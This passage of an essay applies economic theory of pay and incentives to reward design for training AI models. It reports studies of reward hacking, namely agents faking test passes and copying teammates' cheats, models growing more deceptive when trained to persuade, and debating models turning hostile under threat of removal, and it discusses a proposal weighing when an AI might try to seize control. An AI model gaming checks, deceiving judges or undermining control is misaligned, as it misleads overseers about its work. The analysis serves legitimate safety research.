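Training with a pass/fail reward multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so their relative shares stay the same. Suppose the starting model gives three different right answers 10, 22 and 18 per cent of the time and is wrong otherwise. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the ideal trained model would give them 20, 44 and 36 per cent of the time. If a continuous reward instead scored the three answers 1.00, 0.98 and 0.96 and wrong answers 0, the shares would be 75, 22 and 2 per cent. In this ideal case, the continuous reward reduces variety more than the pass/fail reward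 does.

Real models may be unable to reach the ideal. Dymetman illustrates this with a tiny model that writes three-symbol sequences from an alphabet of three symbols. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it chooses the last. The simplest way to pass every time is to repeat one symbol. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the model wrote the same sequence 99.6 per cent of the time.

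Dymetman presents this loss of variety as likely but unproven for large models. It also isn't unique to pass/fail rewards. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), researchers have repeatedly found that training a model to maximise any single score narrows its range of solutions. A finer score didn't preserve variety in the earlier experiment on computer code, where models trained with partial credit solved slightly fewer problems in 16 attempts than those trained on the all-or-nothing reward.

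### When a simpler measure ranks outcomes wrongly

A coarse measure can also reward the wrong outcome. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a measure hackable if it ranks one behavior above another that the true goal ranks higher. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values some rooms more than others but rewards it for the number of rooms it cleans.

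Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. Any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so a robot rewarded for the number of rooms it cleans never gets a higher reward for a worse result. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot gets a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

The following table compares the count with two pass/fail versions. "Safe" means that the measure never prefers a less valuable set of rooms.

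| Reward | Rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 2 | Rooms worth 1, 1.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| One point per room | Safe | Hackable |
| Pass for cleaning at least two rooms | Safe | Hackable |
| Pass for cleaning all three rooms | Safe | Safe |

The strictest pass mark is safe in both cases because no outcome is worth more than a completely clean house. But a robot that never cleans all three rooms would get no reward, so it would learn nothing.

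These results assume that the robot does the same thing every day. Suppose the kitchen is again worth 2, and the robot cleans the attic and bedroom on 55 per cent of days and does nothing on the rest. It averages 1.1 rooms and a value of about 1.4 a day. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day averages one room but a value of 2. Counting rooms therefore gives the worse robot a higher score, even with the values that seemed safe.

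Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose its actions at random with any probabilities, a measure is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true goal does or ranks all behaviour equally. This rules out most fine measures as well as coarse ones. But under their definition, a single wrong ranking makes a measure hackable even if training would never lead a system to exploit it.

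### A faked pass earns full marks

If a model finds a way to make a wrong answer pass, a pass/fail reward gives that answer the same score as a real solution. Verma notes, for example, that a program can pass weak tests without solving the problem.

Faking brings the largest advantage on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely pass. Suppose seven honest programs fail and an eighth passes by exploiting a weak test. Under a pass/fail reward, the fake gets an advantage of +2.65 and the honest programs get −0.38 each. If partial credit gives the honest programs scores evenly spaced from 0.3 to 0.9, the fake's advantage falls to +1.53 and the best honest program gets +1.09. Training still reinforces the fake most, but it also reinforces the better honest attempts.

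Language models that grade answers can also be exploited because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, they may sometimes accept a bluff. If a grader accepts 5 per cent of bluffs, a model that cannot answer a question scores an average of 0.05 points by bluffing and zero by abstaining. With a 3-point penalty for answers marked wrong, the same bluff loses 2.8 points on average, and bluffing beats abstaining only if the grader accepts more than three-quarters of bluffs. The penalty does not protect against a trick that almost always works, so developers need better tests or graders to prevent that.

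### Flattening a continuous reward

Instead of choosing between a pass/fail reward and an unlimited continuous one, developers can keep the continuous scale but make large scores count for less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compare a reward model's score for a new answer, $r$, with its score for a reference answer, $r_{\text{ref}}$, and pay

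$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.50, one that scores 2 points higher gets 0.88, and one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98. Going from 4 points above the reference to 6 adds less than 0.02. The model therefore gains from early improvements but gains little from extreme scores, where the reward model is least reliable.

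The result is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is better than the reference. A developer could turn an estimate of 0.8 into a random pass/fail reward that gives 1 point 80 per cent of the time. This would have the same average but add noise. Fu and colleagues proved that using the probability itself as the reward gives the least noisy training signal.

They tested the method on Gemma2-2B, a small open model, using PPO. PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict rewards, and very large rewards are harder to predict. The table gives the model's win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, on a scale where the model scored 50 before this training.

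| Treatment of the reward | After one pass through the data | At its best point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to limits that moved with recent scores | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| S-shaped curve | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The researchers chose the best point using a different test, so the curve's final score can be higher than its score at that point. The curve prevented the collapse but didn't improve the best version of the model, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would have done as well with the original scores. The curve mainly makes that moment easier to find. Fu and colleagues expect hacking to appear eventually if training continues long enough.

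How developers limit the reward matters. The clipped version probably failed because its ceiling rose with the model's scores, since a fixed ceiling did reduce hacking. When the researchers trained for two passes through the data, the rescaled version got worse but the S-shaped curve did not.

The benefit may be smaller under GRPO. Fu and colleagues saw no hacking with that method even on the original scores, and the curve improved results only slightly. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which can undo the flattening by magnifying the small differences that remain between high scores.

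## How far the findings about workers apply to trained AI systems

Economic models of pay describe someone who knows the terms of a contract and chooses how to respond. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with applying this idea to AI in 2019. They treated a reward model as an incomplete contract and attributed reward hacking to its gaps.

A language model can exploit a gap in a reward scheme without knowing the scheme's terms. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely, so a trick that turns up by chance and earns a high reward can become common. If one answer in 1,000 contains the trick, about one in 125 groups of eight answers will include it.

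Keeping a measure secret protects it less well with trained AI systems than with workers. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents adapted to a market even though they never learned its payment rule and received no feedback. In one version, they came to write less and answer less accurately.

### When faking costs almost nothing

In the earlier comparison of a 10-dollar commission with a 200-dollar bonus for 100 units, each fake sale cost the seller 6 or 12 dollars. A capable AI system might find faking much easier and be better at avoiding detection. The table shows the results for the same sales force of 100, with one seller at each total from 51 to 150 real units.

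| Cost of a fake | Most fakes a seller can get away with | Bonus: sellers who fake | Bonus: fake units | Commission: sellers who fake | Commission: fake units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 dollars | 40 | 33 | 561 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 1 dollar | 40 | 40 | 820 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 1 dollar | 1,000 | 49 | 1,225 | 100 | 100,000 |

In the last row, everyone below the cutoff fakes, but only enough to reach it, whereas the commission gives sellers no reason to stop. For a capable system, a coarse reward may therefore limit how far gaming goes without making it rare.

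But the limit comes from the ceiling on the reward, and a fine scale can have a ceiling too. A commission that stopped paying at 100 units would lead to the same 49 cheats and 1,225 fakes as the bonus. The share of tests a program passes and the S-shaped reward curve both have ceilings, while the raw score from a reward model may not.

When faking is cheap, the bonus also gives sellers less reason to work honestly. A seller who expects to fall short can replace any real sale with a 1-dollar fake, so a real sale is worth making only if the effort is worth less than 1 dollar to the seller. Under the uncapped commission, a real sale still earns 10 dollars, so the seller has reason to make it as long as faking doesn't take time away from selling.

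Capping the reward doesn't limit the harm a model might do to get it. A model that breaks into another company's server to copy an answer earns one pass, the same as one that exploits a badly written test.

### Arguments that depend on attitudes to risk and money

Several arguments for coarse or weak incentives assume that workers dislike risk or losses. In the model by Herweg and colleagues, for example, loss aversion is the reason for using a single bonus. Standard training pushes a model towards a higher average reward, with no adjustment for risk or loss aversion. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, a worker who doesn't mind risk should keep the full value of each extra unit of output, however noisy the measure.

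Reward also costs a developer nothing, so arguments about the expense of large bonuses or how much a firm can credibly promise have no direct equivalent in training. Judging answers still costs money, so a developer may have good reason to use a simple check.

The Mirrlees scheme, with its lenient cutoff and enormous penalty, fails in training for another reason. If answers failed as rarely as the loafing seller did, about once in 740 attempts, all eight answers would pass in about 99 per cent of groups, and those groups would give GRPO no training signal. When one answer failed, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would cancel the size of the penalty.

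Tossing a coin to decide which subject counts would fail too, because a risk-neutral system would put all its effort into the easier subject. Lazear's argument for keeping test topics secret doesn't depend on risk aversion, so developers can still benefit from tests that a model can't predict. They need to keep changing those tests, because a model may see enough of them in training to learn their pattern.

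Developers could also try to make AI systems risk-averse. Forethought, a research organisation, has discussed a proposal for systems that value each further gain less than the last. If that worked, some of the economic arguments about risk would apply again.

### Neglect and noise

The multitask problem applies more directly to AI systems. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to an AI system that divides limited effort between qualities the reward scores and qualities it misses. They prove that the system puts too little effort into the unscored qualities whenever the reward has some influence on its behaviour.

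Suppose a developer values correctness and ease of maintenance equally in code, but the reward scores only correctness. Each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the best split is 50 each. If the system's behaviour depends half on the reward and half on what the developer wants, it spends 80 units on correctness and 20 on ease of maintenance. If its behaviour depends nine-tenths on the reward, the split is 99 to 1.

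Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as systems gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If each tool and each pair needs one check, ten tools need 55 checks (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs) and twenty tools need 210. A developer who can run only two checks per tool would complete 36 per cent of them with ten tools and 19 per cent with twenty. This may overstate the difficulty, because one test of the finished work can cover many interactions.

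This argument does not depend on the number of reward levels. Scoring more qualities would help, and so would weakening the reward's influence. In the earlier school example, a fixed salary worked because teachers were willing to prepare some lessons without extra pay. The closest equivalent to that willingness in a model is the behaviour it had before training on the reward. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can help preserve that behaviour.

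The scores used to train AI systems are also noisy, but a reward model's errors tend to follow patterns that training can exploit, whereas a seller's luck averages out. Wang and colleagues argue that strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual outputs, which the reward model scores inaccurately because they were rare in its training data.

Merging close scores, as in the experiments on hedging words, helps only with small errors of this kind, and a coarser check can create new ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed check may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

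### Competition within a training group

GRPO resembles a tournament, which would give workers a reason to sabotage each other. But the model writes each answer separately, so one answer cannot damage another. The model can improve an answer's relative standing only by raising that answer's own score, and deceiving the judge is one way to do that.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this kind of deception. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. Another language model simulated 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose the message they preferred. The researchers trained the writing model only on the message the majority chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the simulated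 audience's comments.

The trained models won between 50.1% and 57.5% of their contests against the originals. El and Zou used another model to detect harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before training and after training that used the audience's comments.

| Type of content | Qwen: before | Qwen: after | Llama: before | Llama: after |
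|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The models behaved worse in nine of the ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. But the paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

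Most of the changes were also small in absolute terms. Under the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57 per cent, or about 15 flagged pitches instead of nine. Its share of contests won barely changed, so this rise can't be a side effect of winning more often. When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, populism and product misrepresentation still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

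The improvement in persuasion seems to be real, since human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The reward in these experiments was coarse and relative, and El and Zou didn't try a finer or an absolute one. Their results are best read as another example of the multitask problem, because the audience's votes rewarded persuasion but not truthfulness.

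### Agents that share an environment

Agents that work in the same place can interfere with one another, because they may be able to edit the same files or reply to each other's arguments. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Hunger Game Debate* with four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In one version, the models just debated a question. In the other, the researchers told them that only one proposal could win and that the platform would remove the loser.

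Another model rated each contribution for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and personal attacks. The average rating rose from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual questions, from 0.25 to 1.15 on open research questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. The quality of the work also fell. On the essays, for example, the factual accuracy score dropped from 0.50 to 0.26.

Belittling a rival is a mild form of sabotage, and boasting isn't sabotage. The threat of removal introduced competition and raised the stakes at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The ratings were lower on all three tasks with ten competitors than with four. This fits the theory that attacking one rival is less worthwhile when there are many, though the larger group also included different models.

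A neutral judge who commented on each round reduced the hostility, from 1.18 to 0.71 on the essays. But accuracy on the factual questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10 when the judge took part. Ma and colleagues suggest that the comments discouraged the guesses needed to find difficult answers.

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) describes agents that lie and manipulate others to eliminate rivals in games such as Werewolf. Because those games require deception, the results show that models can lie and manipulate but give little indication of how often they would do so at work.

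Competition doesn't always reward harmful behaviour. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma points by choosing content to post. The three highest-scoring agents were the ones that chose harmful content least often, and nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices.

Penalties didn't seem to teach them this. Agents chose harmful content 63.3 per cent of the time after a post had been removed, compared with 34.5 per cent after a round without a penalty. But agents that often choose harmful content also have more posts removed, so this difference doesn't show that removal made agents behave worse.

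### Norms and the spread of cheating

Many workers pass up profitable chances to cheat. In the anagram game, two-thirds of the players on a piece rate made no false claims, although nobody checked their totals. Language models also learn some restraint in training, but it varies between models and can disappear when the situation changes.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming task with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code specifically to pass the test, and allowed them to stop and explain the problem. In many experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, with labels showing what an automatic check had accepted or rejected.

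The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used most.

| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| First round in a team, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The high rate of cheating in the first round came mostly from one sentence, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, but only 4 of 68 did when Vaid removed it from the instructions for teams.

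In another experiment, cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent when agents saw a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A record containing a cheat may therefore both suggest to agents that the system permits cheating and show them how to do it. Having been shown how would explain why many agents still copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents cheated on the new problem if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 per cent if they hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

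Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the others. But on a second problem no agent cheated, so the evidence that cheating spreads through large networks comes from a single programming problem.

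These agents weren't in training, and passing didn't change them. The experiments therefore show how agents respond to what others do, but don't measure the effect of a reward. The experiments also offered no honest way to pass, which probably increased cheating. Rule-breaking had spread among the human charity callers too, but they could still earn something by working honestly.

Models differed so widely that a developer can't assume that a given model has, or lacks, a worker's conscience. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

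Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82 per cent for one that the system had already accepted. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicts that agents that want only their own reward would readily report one another, since they share no goal. A developer could therefore reward one agent for monitoring another. The essay also warns that a monitor might let through misconduct it doesn't expect anyone else to notice.

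### A legal system for training

A design proposed in August 2026 would supplement the reward with institutions like those of a legal system. It partly responds to impossible tasks, such as one for which the developer forgot to supply a necessary file. On such a task, if the only outcomes are pass and fail, a model can score only by faking success.

The design has four main parts:

- The model can appeal against the task or the check. It has to give evidence, such as proof that a file is missing, and state how likely the appeal is to succeed. Difficult cases go to more careful judges and finally to a person.
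- Judges can record outcomes other than pass and fail, such as "unresolved".
- After each task, the model reports any shortcuts it took and estimates whether the main check caught them. A separate reward depends on the accuracy of this report.
- Randomly chosen tasks get an expensive audit, even when the check and the model's report agree that nothing went wrong.

Grading the model's estimates with the Brier score would discourage exaggerated appeals, and experiments by Damani and colleagues support this part of the design.

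The reward for appealing needs careful design, however. A generous reward could lead a model to give up on hard tasks, much as credit for "I don't know" led the model trained by Chen and colleagues to decline many questions. Vaid's agents, by contrast, could stop and report the faulty test, but most of those that saw an accepted cheat copied it. A right of appeal removes the need to fake, but faking successfully may still earn a model more than winning an appeal.

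Audits could remove the incentive to fake success. Suppose an undetected fake earns 1 point, a detected one loses 19 and an honest failure earns nothing. Faking then has an average reward of zero if audits catch 5 per cent of fakes, and a negative one if they catch more. As with the callers whose pledges the charity checked, even infrequent audits could deter a lot of faking, but only if the auditor can recognise a fake.

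That condition is the weakest point of the design. The final judge can make mistakes, and a model and its checker may develop the same blind spots if they train against each other. Rewarding confessions could also teach a model to cheat so that it has something to confess, unless the developer keeps that reward separate from the reward for the task. The developer would also still have to decide what reward the model should get when the label is "unresolved". The design is a sketch, and no experiment has shown that its parts work together.

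### Giving a system most of the reward it wants

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) suggests that if an AI system has come to want high reward for its own sake, developers could give it nearly all of that reward unless they catch it undermining their control. A small bonus for good work would keep it trying.

Suppose a system's honest work scores 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A hack would raise the score to 1, but the system gets nothing if the developer catches the hack. If the reward is just the score, hacking has a higher expected reward than honest work when the chance of getting caught is below 50 per cent. Now suppose the system gets 1 for any work that shows no sign of subversion, plus 0.05 times its score. Honest work gets 1.025 and an undetected hack gets 1.05, so hacking has a higher expected reward only when the chance of getting caught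 is below about 2.4 per cent.

The same change reduces the reward for honest effort. Improving the work from 0.5 to 1 now adds 0.025 to the reward instead of 0.5. The proposal therefore works mainly by weakening the incentive to score well, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended for work that is hard to measure.

A scheme that combines a reward of 1 for most answers with a small bonus wouldn't work as an ordinary GRPO reward, because GRPO would subtract the shared 1 and scale up the small differences left by the bonus. Redwood Research instead proposes the scheme for systems already in use. The developer would calculate the training update that a reward of 1 would produce but leave the deployed model unchanged. The reward would matter only to a system that wants reward itself.

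Developers would first have to find out what a system wants. Redwood Research suggests looking for a payment that the system values as much as a 99 per cent chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. In an early trial, Claude 4.6 Opus generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity, and in the other it refused both options.

A system also has to believe the promise. In theory, if it wanted only things that developers could cheaply provide, it would try to seize control only if its chance of success were more than 0.99 times its confidence that they would keep providing them. If it were 80 per cent confident, the threshold would be about 79 per cent.

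The proposal could backfire if the system also has larger ambitions. Once its wish for reward is satisfied, the system might act mainly on those ambitions, although the risk of losing the reward would still give it a reason for caution. Redwood Research also accepts that the method wouldn't control a vastly more powerful system.

The more immediate risk is lower effort. A coding agent whose program has failed ten times may stop trying if another attempt can add almost nothing to its reward. Redwood Research thinks a little more training might fix this, and says developers can test for it before using the method widely. But training a system to care more about the bonus could also make the guaranteed reward less satisfying. Developers would need to find out whether an AI system responds well to a higher guaranteed reward, as the Chicago callers did to a higher base wage.
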